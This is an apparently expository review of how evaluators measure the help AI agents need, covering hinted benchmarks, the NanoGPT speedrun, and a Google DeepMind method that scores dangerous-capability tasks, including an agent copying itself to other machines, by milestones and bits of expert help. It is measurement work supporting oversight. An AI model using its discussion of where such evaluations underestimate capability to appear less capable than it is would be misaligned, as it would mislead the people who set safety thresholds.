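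FlexAttention came out in August 2024, possibly too late for the models to have learned about it in training. To test whether this was the obstacle, Zhao and colleagues gave the models material from the blog post that introduced the tool, including usage examples. Recovery dropped to 6% for o3-mini and from 9% to 7% for R1, so missing knowledge of the tool explains at most part of the difficulty. The agent still had to fit the tool into an existing training script with very different context lengths, and a usage example may not help much with that.

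An agent given a hint can also fail because the hint is wrong or incomplete. The researchers corrected R1's drafts, but the error about the learning rate remained, and a description can omit a setting that the speedup depends on. A human engineer working from the same three texts would have been a useful control, but the benchmark compares the agents only with the contestants who made the original improvements.

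Success with a hint doesn't show whether the agent could have found the idea itself. Even success without a hint is weaker evidence of inventiveness than it seems, because most of these ideas were already in the research literature. METR classified the speedrun's records by origin and found that Muon was the only invention among the first 20. The others applied or adapted existing techniques. A good unguided score on these tasks would mostly show that an agent can pick a suitable published technique and make it work, which is valuable but different from inventing a new one like Muon.

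### Models that may have seen the records

The human scripts were public before some of the models finished training, so a model might remember the next record. That memory would raise its unguided score by giving it a hint the evaluator didn't supply. Its guided score might rise less, because the evaluator's hint already contained the same information. The guidance gap would then shrink even though the model was no better at finding ideas.

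Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that neither R1 nor o3-mini accurately reproduced the speedups, so memory can't have helped these two models much, whatever they had seen in training. The same argument would not apply to a newer model that scored 90%, because all 21 records have now been public for more than a year.

An evaluator can start from the latest record, which has no successor yet. METR recommends this to prevent direct copying, but notes that it doesn't rule out indirect exposure through published papers. It also works badly for graded hints, because nobody can describe the next improvement before someone has found it. A hinted test that avoids prior exposure would need a private solution that the evaluator knows and the model has never seen.

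Another difficulty is that AI systems have started to contribute to the records. By April 2026, four of the 77 records credited an AI agent together with a human. One agent, described in *Aster* (2026), cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by making the code use memory more efficiently. Another found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings for months. METR rates all four contributions as shallow to moderate, but says the same of many recent human ones. Nobody has published how much the humans directed the agents, so these records can't be treated as unguided results.

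### What newer models do without hints

The main tests with 2026 models use other versions of the speedrun and give no hints, so they don't directly update the scores in the table above.

Gains toward the original goal of reducing training time are still small. METR (2026) started six runs from a March 2026 record with a training time of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 mistook random variation for improvement, and their final scripts were no faster than the baseline on retesting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, but METR estimates that the same gains would have taken at most about $3,000 of human labor. It estimates that each 1% of speedup takes $2,500 of labor, so the improvement was at most slightly more than 1%. The agents started from a script that contestants had refined for almost two years, so they faced a harder problem than most of the 19 tasks.

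*NanoGPT-Bench*, from the AI company Intology, gives agents a longer stretch of the competition. Codex, Claude Code and Autoresearch recovered 9.3% of the progress that humans had made in five months. They used most of their computing time to tune settings and seldom tried new algorithms.

The results are much better on the speedrun's optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of time and restricts the agent mainly to changing the optimizer and related settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps in May, against a human baseline of 2,990. Those agents could look at other contestants' proposals, so how much help they got depended on what they chose to read. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, the company cut off internet access and ran 18 models from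 a baseline of 3,290 steps.

The human record was by then 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 564 of the 690 steps between the starting point and the record, or 81.7%. This is the same calculation as the fraction of speedup recovered, but applied to many human improvements at once. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% of the gap, GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9% and GPT-5.5 8.1%. These are each model's best results, usually chosen from at least three runs, and Fable 5's took almost nine days.

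Given Fable 5's result, the strongest current models would very likely now recover half or more of a typical improvement when given pseudocode, at least if the change concerns the optimizer. The evidence is weaker for changes to low-level GPU code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol improved substantially over GPT-5.5 on a time-based version with one H100. However, that version scores agents by the percentage they cut from the starting time, so the 72.38% given for the best human solution is not comparable with a recovery fraction.

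The newer runs also suggest that having the right idea is still not enough. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of them, and almost every model came across the same winning techniques. Weaker models often discarded a good technique after one unlucky run or a bug of their own. Grok 4.5 discarded the same useful normalization step twice this way. The stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and retried failed ideas after the rest of the script had changed. Naming the technique in a hint would have given Grok 4.5 little it hadn't already thought of, but advice on how to test it might have helped.

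## InnovatorBench and two later agent tasks: single hints that locate a failure

To find out why an agent failed a task, an evaluator can guess what it lacks, supply only that, and run the task again. For example, Grok 4.5 discarded a good technique, and rerunning the task with advice about testing could show whether that advice would have prevented the mistake. If the agent succeeds with the help, it could already do everything else the task required. If it still fails, it either has another problem or could not use the help.

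An agent with two faults will still fail if the evaluator corrects only one, so the evaluator also needs a run that corrects both. An agent that fails once may succeed on its next attempt without a hint, so the evaluator has to repeat the runs without the hint too.

### A supplied solution that lowered the average

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *InnovatorBench*, supplied the largest piece possible, the solution itself. They built 20 tasks from 14 papers, mostly on training language models, by deleting each paper's main new idea from its code and leaving the rest working. The agent has to match or beat the paper's result, using any method. A score near 0 means no improvement on a baseline, and a score of about 80 means a result as good as the reference solution's. One task is to change GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, so that the model being trained does not become too sure of its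 answers early on and stop exploring. The agent has 48 hours and eight graphics processors for this task.

The main evaluation includes no hints. In a further test, Wu and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4 the reference solution as a hint right after the task description, and the model still had to implement it. They estimate that an experienced researcher who followed the hint would get about 80% of the score. The table shows the average score of the last submission in each research area.

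| Research area | Tasks | Without hint | With hint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data construction | 4 | 25.47 | 15.21 | −10.26 |
| Data filtering | 3 | 30.89 | 16.87 | −14.02 |
| Data augmentation | 5 | 22.73 | 1.00 | −21.73 |
| Loss design | 3 | 12.98 | 22.65 | +9.67 |
| Reward design | 2 | 11.56 | 15.06 | +3.50 |
| Scaffold construction | 3 | 36.63 | 21.04 | −15.59 |
| All tasks | 20 | 24.01 | 13.88 | −10.13 |

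Loss and reward functions define what a model learns to optimize. Wu and colleagues argue that designing them takes exploration, which the hint lets the agent skip. In the three data areas, they think the agent could not code the supplied solution correctly, and that small errors in implementing it did more harm than using the simpler method the agent would have chosen itself. The expert notes in ScienceAgentBench similarly led agents to write fewer programs that ran. Wu and colleagues do not discuss scaffold construction, where the score fell on all three tasks.

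Part of this explanation is well supported. Having the idea was clearly not enough, because no hinted run scored above 53, while the solution should score about 80. On five tasks, the agent scored zero with and without the hint, so the missing idea cannot have been the only obstacle there. Wu and colleagues also found early on that even the most advanced model could not generate and save training data correctly, so they added scripts to make the augmentation tasks easier.

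But weak coding could explain why the scores fell only if the supplied method was harder to implement than the agent's own choice, because the agent was no better at coding without the hint. The averages cover two to five tasks, with one reported run per task at each level, which is too little data to show this. With the hint, the score rose on six tasks and fell on nine. If the hint made no difference and each of these 15 scores was equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 60% of the time. Two of the nine losses also nearly disappear if one counts each run's best submission instead of its last.

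Two tasks account for about two thirds of the overall loss. In one, the agent selects 800 math problems for training a model to reason, and Claude's score fell from 81 to 29. In the other, it creates training data about people's changing mental states, and the score fell from 86 to 5. Claude had already matched or beaten the reference solution on both tasks without the hint, so it wasn't missing an idea that the hint could supply. These two unhinted scores were also the most likely to drop on a rerun, with or without a hint. None of Claude's other unhinted runs scored above 64, and the three other models in the study scored 5 or less on both tasks. When the two tasks are excluded, the average falls only from 17.4 to 13.5 with the hint, and the score for data filtering rises.

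The gains come from just as few tasks. Most of the improvement in loss design comes from the GRPO task, whose score rose from 4.5 to 29.4, and all of the improvement in reward design comes from one task, whose score rose from 23 to 30.

The running times suggest another possible cause of the losses. On the mental-states task, the agent had 48 hours but stopped after 40 minutes with the hint, compared with five and a half hours without it. On a task about English–Tamil medical translation, it also stopped after 40 minutes with the hint, compared with more than four hours without it, and scored 9 instead of 39. Overall, the hinted run was longer in five of the six tasks that improved and shorter in six of the nine that got worse. The agent may have stopped early because its copy of the solution failed, as Wu and colleagues' explanation would predict, or it may have settled for a first attempt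 because the hint gave it a solution to follow. Rerunning the tasks with a working implementation added to the hint would test the coding explanation.

Wu and colleagues also mention a score penalty for using the hint tool but do not say whether they applied it here. They probably did not, since the hinted run on the mental-states task scored 5.00, the same score two other models got without hints.

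### The right algorithm with the wrong data

The hints in *The Agent's First Day* are smaller, and for one task the paper also reports a run with two corrections at once. In this task, GPT-4o acts as a marketing intern who has to maximize a campaign's exposure within an advertising budget. It first reads the density of target users from a heat map image of the city, then calculates the cost and exposure of each advertising channel and picks the best set that the budget allows.

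One hint gives the correct density figures. Another is advice to treat the choice as a knapsack problem, in which one picks the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. Each score is the share of intermediate checks (checkpoints) that the agent passed.

| | Agent's own density figures | Correct figures supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No advice on the algorithm | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Knapsack advice | 0.85 | 1.00 |

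The numbers fit a list of 13 checkpoints, of which the agent passed 4, 8, 11 and 13.

The agent's answer was wrong despite its score of 0.85, because it had applied the right algorithm to its own faulty density figures. Given the correct figures and no advice on the algorithm, it calculated correctly but did not choose the channels optimally. Only the run with both hints produced the best plan. If only the best plan counts as a pass, that run scores 1, while the unhinted run and both single-hint runs score 0.

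The two ways of scoring also disagree about how the hints work together. Let $s_0$ be the score without hints, $s_D$ the score with the correct data, $s_A$ the score with the algorithm and $s_{DA}$ the score with both. The interaction between the hints is

$$I = s_{DA} - s_D - s_A + s_0.$$

With the checkpoint scores, $I$ is −0.16, meaning each hint adds less when the other is present, as if the two partly overlapped. With pass/fail scores, $I$ is 1, because the agent passes only when it has both hints. The pass/fail result describes the task better, since no algorithm can correct a misread map. A developer who relied on the checkpoint scores would also work on algorithms first, because the algorithm hint added 0.54 and the data hint only 0.31, although the agent needed both to produce a correct plan.

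In another task, planning a team-building event, the score stopped rising after the first hint. GPT-4o scored 0.17 without help, mainly because it chose an invalid date. With the valid dates and all the necessary data files, it scored 0.72. Advice on which data to use and how to work out distances from the map left the score at 0.72, and so did a full strategy for finding the best plan. *The Agent's First Day* concludes that the remaining problem was precise calculation. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the later hints not raising the score. Supplying the correct travel distances would have tested it directly. The first hint also combined dates with files, so the dates alone might not explain the large gain.

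### A page of advice about buying lamps

In *Memphis*, the agent manages two simulated workers in Cairo over chat. It has 7,000 Egyptian pounds and two shifts to deliver as many USB desk lamps built from components as it can. The hint gives practical knowledge about the city and about how earlier attempts went wrong. The simulation draws on the record of a real attempt, in which GPT-6.1 Sol managed two human workers for five shifts and produced two lamps.

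The one-page hint is written as notes from a previous manager. It names the electronics market and explains that the common 12-volt lights can run from a USB port with a cheap adapter cable. It adds that shop staff usually know an electrician and that phone-accessory shops sell suitable stands, a few at a time. The rest lists earlier managers' mistakes, such as spending the first shift only looking around, ordering the wiring too late and leaving for the client's address with no time to spare. It also advises comparing the price of a stand with the whole budget.

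Sol's rise from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps per trial comes from the final round, which had five trials at each level. Two earlier rounds on previous versions of the simulator gave similar gains. Pooled over the three rounds, the hint added 8.5 lamps per trial (6.9 to 10.1), and the score rose on every seed in every round.

The clearest change was in whether Sol bought stands. In one unhinted trial, Sol turned down five folding stands and five clamp arms within the first fifteen minutes. Three days later it had the workers strap lights to water bottles. The lights sat about 11 cm above the desk and did not light the page properly, and none of these lamps counted. With the hint and the same seed, Sol bought every tall stand in two districts and delivered nine lamps. With a 180-pound stand, a lamp costs about 290 pounds including wiring, so the budget could pay for more than twenty lamps before transport.

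But that decision explains only two of the five unhinted trials. In two others, Sol relied on ready-made USB light strips and stopped looking when the first shops ran out. In the remaining trial, it ordered the wiring on the final afternoon, and two finished lamps were still two minutes from the client's door at the deadline. The hint covers all three mistakes, so the 8.5 lamps measure the value of the whole page, and the sentence about stand prices may account for only part of it.

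The simulator also makes the hint's plan somewhat too easy. The simulated electricians who wired the lights kept all 20 of their promised times, while those in the real attempt missed three out of five. *Memphis* estimates that realistic delays would reduce each hinted trial's result by about 0.04 lamps, or by 1.2 to 2.3 under a pessimistic assumption. Even a reduction of 2.3 would leave a gap of almost six lamps.

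The same page helped Claude Opus 5.5 less. Over 15 trials at each level, its mean rose from 2.2 to 4.6 lamps, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.3 to 4.4. One of the three rounds showed no gain. The researchers had revised the hint around Sol's mistakes, and Opus made a different one. It usually bought every tall stand in two or three districts and never sent a worker to the districts that had more. The hint warns that stands are scarce but does not name other places to look. Even with the hint, Opus rejected thirteen tall stands in one trial as too low without asking their height. The models also ran in different scaffolds, which could account for some of the difference.

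### An idea, an intermediate result and practical knowledge

InnovatorBench's hint supplied an idea, the density figures supplied an intermediate result, and the Cairo notes supplied practical knowledge. A failure is easiest to locate when the hint is an intermediate result, because the agent can use the figures as they are and an evaluator can check that it did. If the plan is still wrong, the fault must lie in a later step.

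An agent given a hint in InnovatorBench still has to turn the idea into working code. The solution can require hours of training and many correct settings, so a failure could come from the code, a missing detail in the hint or stopping too soon. The knapsack advice was easier to use because it pointed to a textbook algorithm that GPT-4o could apply at once. It also matters whether anyone has shown that the help is sufficient. GPT-4o got a perfect score on the advertising task with both hints, and across the audited rounds of *Memphis*, for every seed, Sol delivered at least ten lamps in at least one hinted trial. For InnovatorBench, the only evidence is the estimate of what an experienced researcher could do.

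Practical knowledge helps mostly by changing decisions, so its value depends on which decisions the agent would otherwise get wrong. It also often comes in a bundle, because a predecessor's notes would cover everything that went wrong. To locate Sol's problem more precisely, an evaluator could split the page into market facts and warnings about earlier mistakes, then run each half on the five seeds. That would take ten more trials of about 4 to 10 hours each.

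## Expert help counted in bits

It is hard to tell how much more help a page of notes gives than a line of advice. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposes measuring help in bits, the unit of information. One group of its tasks tests whether an agent could set up copies of itself on other machines and obtain the resources to run them. An agent that almost never succeeds scores 0% without help, and its score can stay at 0% even as it gets closer to succeeding. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Mary Phuong says she hopes the number of bits an agent needs will change more smoothly than a yes-or-no result. Evaluators could then plot that number over time and predict when a model will reach a danger threshold.

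The evaluators first test the agent on the whole task. If it never succeeds, they divide the task into stages and test it on each one separately. If it still fails, a human expert chooses among the actions it proposes.

### Multiplying the success rates of stages

In the milestone method, the evaluator starts the agent at the beginning of each stage as if it had already completed the earlier ones. Phuong and colleagues used human-written solutions to prepare these starting states. If $p_i$ is the agent's success rate at stage $i$ once the earlier stages are done, the estimate for a task with $k$ stages is

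$$P(\text{success}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k.$$

In Cybench, the agent works through all the subtask questions in a single run. Here each stage gets its own runs, so an agent that always fails the first stage can still be tested on the fourth.

Running each stage separately also makes the estimate much less noisy. Suppose an agent passes each of four stages 20% of the time, so it completes the whole task once in 625 runs. In 100 complete runs, there is an 85% chance of no successes, and the standard deviation of the estimated rate is about 250% of the true rate. With 100 runs at each stage, which is about as much work if the stages are equally long, the standard deviation falls to about 41%. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, show that dividing a task this way never increases the variance, provided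 the agent has to pass the stages in that order.

### Forty failures and a bound of 1 in 2,700

On one four-stage task, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both failed all ten runs at every stage. Multiplying the observed success rates gives zero, but ten tries per stage are too few to support that estimate. Phuong and colleagues instead reported that the chance of completing the task in one try was below 1 in 2,700. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation.

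The calculation starts from a prior for each stage, an assumption about its success rate before any runs. The priors are uniform, so every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely and the average is 1/2. After ten failures at a stage, low rates become much more likely and the average falls to 1/12. Because the four priors are independent, the average for the whole task is $(1/12)^4$, or 1 in 20,736. The reported bound is higher than this average because it is set so that, given the priors and the failures, the true rate has a 97.5% probability of lying below it.

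Forty short runs, ten at each of four stages, can support a bound as low as 1 in 2,700 because the success rates at the four stages are multiplied together. With a uniform prior on the task as a whole, an evaluator would need almost 10,000 failed complete runs to get below that number. By the same standard, ten failures at a single stage still allow a success rate of up to 28% there, but an agent that good at all four stages would be unlikely to fail every run.

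The priors can lower the bound too. With four stages and no runs at all, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 34%, and with ten stages it gives 0.8%. An evaluator could make a task look out of reach just by dividing it more finely. In this case, though, the failures matter far more than the priors. The method that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use needs no priors, and for one complete try it gives an even lower limit of about 1 in 16,600. (The two numbers mean different things. The first describes what to believe given the priors, while the second comes from a procedure that errs at most 2.5% of the time, whatever the true rates are.)

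Both numbers also depend on the assumptions that the agent must pass these four stages in this order and that it does no better from states it reaches itself than from the prepared ones.

### Choosing among the agent's own proposals

The second method, expert best-of-N, is for stages that the agent cannot pass. At each step, the model samples N possible actions, and the software lists them from most to least probable according to the model. The expert picks the first action on the list that seems to make progress. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, which implements the method, samples 16 actions by default.

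The expert's help consists only of choosing among the 16 actions. Unlike the hints in ScienceAgentBench or InnovatorBench, it adds no ideas, facts or code. If none of the actions is any good, the expert cannot supply a better one.

One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question between equally likely options. Three such questions pick out one action among eight, and in general a choice among N actions carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits on average. An expert who makes five choices among eight actions therefore supplies at most 15 bits. If only one of the eight actions would have worked each time, an agent choosing at random would get all five right with probability

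$$\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^5 = 2^{-15} = \frac{1}{32{,}768}.$$

This is how a count of bits turns into an estimate of unaided success. Phuong and colleagues used a different charge, which depends on the position $i$ of the chosen action in the list:

$$\text{bits} = \log_2\big(i(i+1)\big).$$

The first action on the list counts as 1 bit of help, the second as 2.6, the eighth as 6.2 and the sixteenth as 8.1. This is equivalent to assuming that the right action is first with probability 1/2, second with probability 1/6, third with probability 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1 over an endless list. Choosing an action further down the list corrects the model more, so it makes sense to count it as more bits. Under this rule, five choices among eight actions can total anywhere from 5 bits, which implies a success rate of 1 in 32, to 31 bits, which implies about 1 in 1.9 billion.

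*Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, gives results for three models on ten of these tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed alone | Stages passed | Bits of help for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 |

All the models score zero unguided, but the stages and the bits both rank them in the same order. Gemini 1.5 Pro needed 15% fewer bits than Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Its 11,046 bits are absurd as a probability, because they would mean that it completes all ten tasks once in 2^11,046 tries, a number with more than 3,300 digits.

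A total of 11,046 bits is also hard to reach by choosing actions, since it would require 1,366 choices even if the expert took the last of 16 actions every time. Most of the bits probably come from a third method, which Phuong describes in the talk as a last resort. A human writes out a solution, and the evaluators measure the probability the model gives it. A command of 30 tokens adds 30 bits if the model gives each token a probability of one half, even if the model would have written an equally good command in different words. If most of the bits do come from this method, the differences between the models in the last column may reflect how well each predicts one person's way of working.

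### Ten tasks with known success rates

Checking the two methods requires tasks that agents complete often enough for the true rate to be measurable. Højmark and colleagues used ten, several adapted from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. The tasks are puzzles and small programming jobs with two to eight stages, and the agent had to submit an answer after every stage. GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted each task 100 times from start to finish.

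The researchers graded these complete runs in two ways. Strict grading requires a correct answer at every stage, in the right order, while outcome grading depends only on the final answer. For the milestone method, they then ran each stage 100 times, starting the later stages from the agent's own successful runs. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | Final answer correct (%) | Every stage correct (%) | Milestone estimate (%) | Expert estimate (%) |
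|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Marathon pace | 25 | 20 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Collatz sequence | 76 | 72 | 66.6 | 13.8 |
| Scavenger hunt | 79 | 46 | 39.2 | 0.4 |
| Freon volume | 91 | 58 | 55.6 | 0.2 |
| Double then double | 96 | 96 | 95.2 | 0.4 |

With strict grading, only one of the ten measured rates fell outside the 97.5% interval around the milestone method's estimate. With outcome grading, seven did, and the method underestimated the rate on all ten tasks. On average, the agents gave the correct final answer in 58% of runs, while the method estimated 44%.

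The milestone method measures success only along the route that the evaluator laid out. In the freon task, the agent got the right final answer in 91 of 100 runs but passed every stage in only 58, so in 33 runs it reached that answer without a complete set of correct submissions. An agent may do the stages in another order, skip one, or solve one without reporting it properly. In one Cybench challenge, for example, GPT-4o found the flag but none of the intermediate answers. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which each stage depends on the one before, which favors the method. They expect a larger bias in work such as debugging a big codebase, where there may be several sensible places to start.

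Most of these tasks are far easier than the ones the method is meant for. Success is rare only on "agent script", in which the agent edits a small program, runs it and edits it again based on the output. The milestone estimate for that task is about 30 times lower than the rate of correct final answers. That factor is very rough because it is based on three successes in 100 runs, but an error of this size matters more for a dangerous task than the difference between 76% and 67%.

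The expert method did much worse. For each task, an expert guided three runs, choosing among 16 actions at every step. The estimated success rate averaged 3%, compared with a true average of 58%, even though the researchers left out guided runs that failed, which can only have raised the estimates. The estimates also ranked the tasks incorrectly. "Double then double", in which the agent submits 1 and keeps doubling it, has the highest success rate, but its estimate is half that of "agent script", which has the lowest.

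### When several actions would have worked

The agent needed no help on the doubling task, but the formula still counts one bit each time the expert accepts the first action on the list. Over the task's eight stages, that adds up to eight bits, which implies a success rate of $(1/2)^8$, or 0.4%, the figure in the table.

The simpler version, which counts each choice among eight actions as 1/8, has the same problem. If $g$ of the eight actions would have made progress, the agent's own chance of making progress at that step is $g/8$. The results over five steps are as follows.

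| Actions that would have worked | Agent's own chance over five steps | Estimate from 15 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 1 in 32,768 | 1 in 32,768 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 32,768 |
| 7 of 8 | 51% | 1 in 32,768 |

The expert has to choose one action in every case, so the number of choices cannot show whether the other seven were useless or just as good. Counting by position in the list is less extreme because, when there are many good actions, one will often be near the top. But it still counts each step as at most 1/2, so the estimate cannot be higher than 1 in 32 after five steps, or about one in a million after twenty.

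Højmark and colleagues explain this with importance sampling, a standard technique for studying rare events. The technique makes the event more common, here by letting an expert choose, and then multiplies the result by a weight that corrects for the change. The correct weight for a step is close to 1 if almost any action would work, but the expert method uses $1/(i(i+1))$ whatever the agent's real chances are.

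Changing the formula would not fix this completely. A trivial step, such as printing "hello world" after finding a bug, adds at least one bit to a task but hardly changes its success rate. With enough of these steps, an easy task would have as many bits as a hard one but still a very different success rate, so no formula could convert bits into the correct success rate for both.

A better approach is to have the expert count how many of the sampled actions would make progress and use that share as the step's success rate. In an early test with ten actions per step, this gave 98% for the doubling task, close to the true 96%, but only 24% for the freon task, against a true 91%. One likely reason is that this approach treats every rejected action as a dead end, whereas an agent can take a useless step and recover. Counting also takes more of the expert's time, which was already the main resource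 the method needed.

### What a record of failures certifies

The bound of 1 in 2,700 applies to one try at the whole task, but an agent in use might try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore also use the forty failures to calculate how many attempts can be covered by a record without any successes. They call such a record a clean sheet. An attempt here means one try at one stage.

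The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. If it keeps every stage it has passed, it needs only four successes in total. The worst case that fits the record reasonably well is a success rate of 8.8% at each stage, since an agent that good would fail all forty runs 2.5% of the time. With $B$ attempts, there are $B-3$ places where a row of four successes could begin, so the chance of completing the task is at most

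$$(B-3) \times 0.088^4.$$

The risk stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, or up to 185 by a more exact computer calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the risk passes 1% at the eleventh attempt.

The same record therefore supports a guarantee over 185 attempts if the agent always starts over after a failure, or 10 if it keeps its progress, and the milestone runs do not show which case applies. An agent that has installed a program or opened an account does not usually lose it when the next command fails, so the lower number is probably closer for many tasks. The difference is even greater for larger guarantees. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 failures if the agent always starts over and about 16 million if it keeps its progress.

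### Prepared states and states the agent reaches itself

These guarantees also require that, at every point in a real run, the agent's chance of passing the next stage is no higher than the rate measured from the prepared state. Testing from prepared states cannot check this.

Suppose that in one run out of ten, the agent finds an approach that works for both stages of a two-stage task, and otherwise it fails at both. It succeeds 10% of the time from a fresh start at either stage, so the milestone method estimates a 1% success rate for the whole task. But in a full run, an agent that has passed the first stage has already found the right approach and will pass the second too, so the true rate is 10%.

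The error can also go the other way. A person who prepares a state usually leaves the files in order, while an agent may pass a stage with a clumsy solution that causes trouble later. In the "agent script" task, the estimate was 0.1% when the later stage started from the agent's own solutions, which were mostly poor, and 4.3% when it started from a human-written one. Changing only the starting state raised the estimate by a factor of more than 40. Under strict grading, one of 100 complete runs succeeded, which is too few to tell which estimate was closer.

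A low milestone estimate is therefore weak evidence that an agent cannot do a task, especially when other routes to the goal exist. The success rates of individual stages are more useful. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed nine more stages than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which shows a definite improvement without any multiplication.

### Bits as a record of help

The bits from an expert's choices are also useful as a record of what the expert did. In a hypothetical run of five steps, the expert picks the first, first, sixth, first and second action on the list. These choices count as 1, 1, 5.4, 1 and 2.6 bits, or 11 bits in total. The third step took almost half of the help, so a developer improving the agent should look there first, even if the implied success rate of 1 in 2,016 is far too low.

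Three of the 11 bits come from steps where the expert accepted the model's most probable action, so listing the position of each chosen action is more informative than giving only the total. The number of proposals also matters, because an expert choosing from 16 can find a good action that is not among the first eight.

Two models' totals are comparable only if the models face the same tasks with the same number of proposals, take steps of similar size, and have experts who judge progress in the same way. Step size matters because an agent can use just one bit of help for ten commands if it puts them in one script, but uses at least ten bits if it types them one at a time.

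## RECODE-H: five levels of feedback while the agent works

With expert best-of-N, a person steps in before each action. Help can also come after a failed attempt, as when a supervisor returns a draft with comments. The evaluator can then set the kind of comments in advance, but not how many the agent gets. An agent that solves the task on its first attempt gets no help, while one that keeps failing gets further comments each round.

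RECODE-H, a benchmark from 2025, gives agents feedback while they work on research code. It has 102 tasks with unit tests, which are short automatic checks of a piece of code. A simulated researcher responds to the agent's attempts with one of five levels of feedback.

Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *ConvCodeWorld*, separated the ingredients of such feedback. A model writes programs for 1,140 Python problems and gets up to ten rounds of feedback on each. It always sees compiler messages. Han and colleagues then add test results (none, some or all of the tests) and written comments (none, a novice's or an expert's), which makes nine combinations. Five of these form a sequence of increasing help, separate from RECODE-H's own five levels. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program has to average each column of a table but divides by zero when a column is empty:

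1. With compiler messages only, the model learns nothing, because the program compiles.
2. With some of the tests, it learns of the bug only if one of them includes an empty column.
3. With all the tests, it gets the error message and the input that caused it.
4. With a novice's comment as well, it reads the same error in words, perhaps with a guess at the cause, which may be wrong.
5. With an expert's comment instead, it reads where the fault is and how to fix it, for instance by checking the column's length before dividing.

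The table gives the share of problems for which the model wrote a correct program within ten rounds. Scores with compiler messages alone were almost the same as on the first attempt.

| Model | First attempt (%) | Some tests (%) | All tests (%) | All tests, novice (%) | All tests, expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 60.3 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50.8 | 60.5 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 86.2 |
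| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4 | 56.2 | 64.8 | 70.8 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4 | 38.4 | 40.0 | 51.8 | 83.7 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 21.8 | 22.9 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 55.2 |

The novice's comment mostly restates the test results, yet it added almost 12 points for Llama 3.1 8B and only 2 for GPT-4. The larger model could apparently interpret the raw output without help. More feedback did not always help. Qwen1.5 32B solved 75.9% of the problems with expert comments alone but only 57.1% when it was also given all the tests.

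Han and colleagues also give more credit for earlier success, with 1 for a correct first attempt, 1/2 for a correct second, 1/3 for a third and so on. GPT-4's average credit implies that between 43% and 77% of the problems it recovered at the fifth level took only one round of feedback.

### Stronger agents have fewer failures to correct

Let $f$ be the success rate on the first attempt and $r$ the share of failed problems that the model solves after feedback. The guidance gap is then

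$$g = (1-f)\,r.$$

At the fifth level, GPT-4o solved 72% of the problems it had previously failed, while CodeLlama 7B solved only 43%. Their gains in points were similar (35.4 and 33.4) because CodeLlama had failed more problems to begin with.

In *A-ProS* (2026), one model debugs another's solutions to programming contests. The paper reports gains of 133–174% over the starting score for pairings with GPT-4 and 74–100% for pairings with GPT-5, and concludes that weaker models benefit disproportionately. This conclusion can reverse when gains are measured in percentage points. With DeepSeek-R1 as the debugger, GPT-5 finished at 41% and GPT-4 at 26%, and the reported ranges imply that GPT-5 gained at least 17 points and GPT-4 at most about 16.5.

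An evaluator can make the help equal by starting every model from the same failed program. Han and colleagues did this in a second benchmark, ConvCodeBench, which replays CodeLlama 7B's programs and the comments on them. The rankings mostly agreed with those from live feedback. But with all the tests and expert comments, GPT-4 led GPT-4o by 6 points when each model revised its own code, while GPT-4o led by almost 2 points when both revised CodeLlama's. The replay removes the difference in help, but it tests a slightly different skill, repairing another model's program.

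### Trying again without new information

Some of the gain after feedback would occur if the model tried again without feedback. ConvCodeWorld cannot measure how much, because its condition with only compiler messages gives a model almost no reason to change a program that compiles. The benchmark also counts a problem as solved if any version is correct, which rewards extra attempts much as pass@k does.

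In the control runs of *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), the model is shown its previous code, told that it is uncertain whether the code passes, and required to refine it. In the comparison runs, it is also shown an automatic judge's score and the first failed test. Both allow up to eight further submissions and keep the best, so the difference between their results is due to the feedback.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes a similar comparison on 2,000 deliberately damaged responses. A large model fixed 86.3% of them without feedback and 95.6% with it, while a small model fixed 42.7% and 77.9%. About nine tenths of the large model's repairs, and a little over half of the small model's, needed no feedback. The paper notes that the small model benefits more, and its gain is larger in percentage points (35 against 9). But the gains are similar as a share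 of the responses each model failed to fix without feedback, at 61% for the small model and 68% for the large one.

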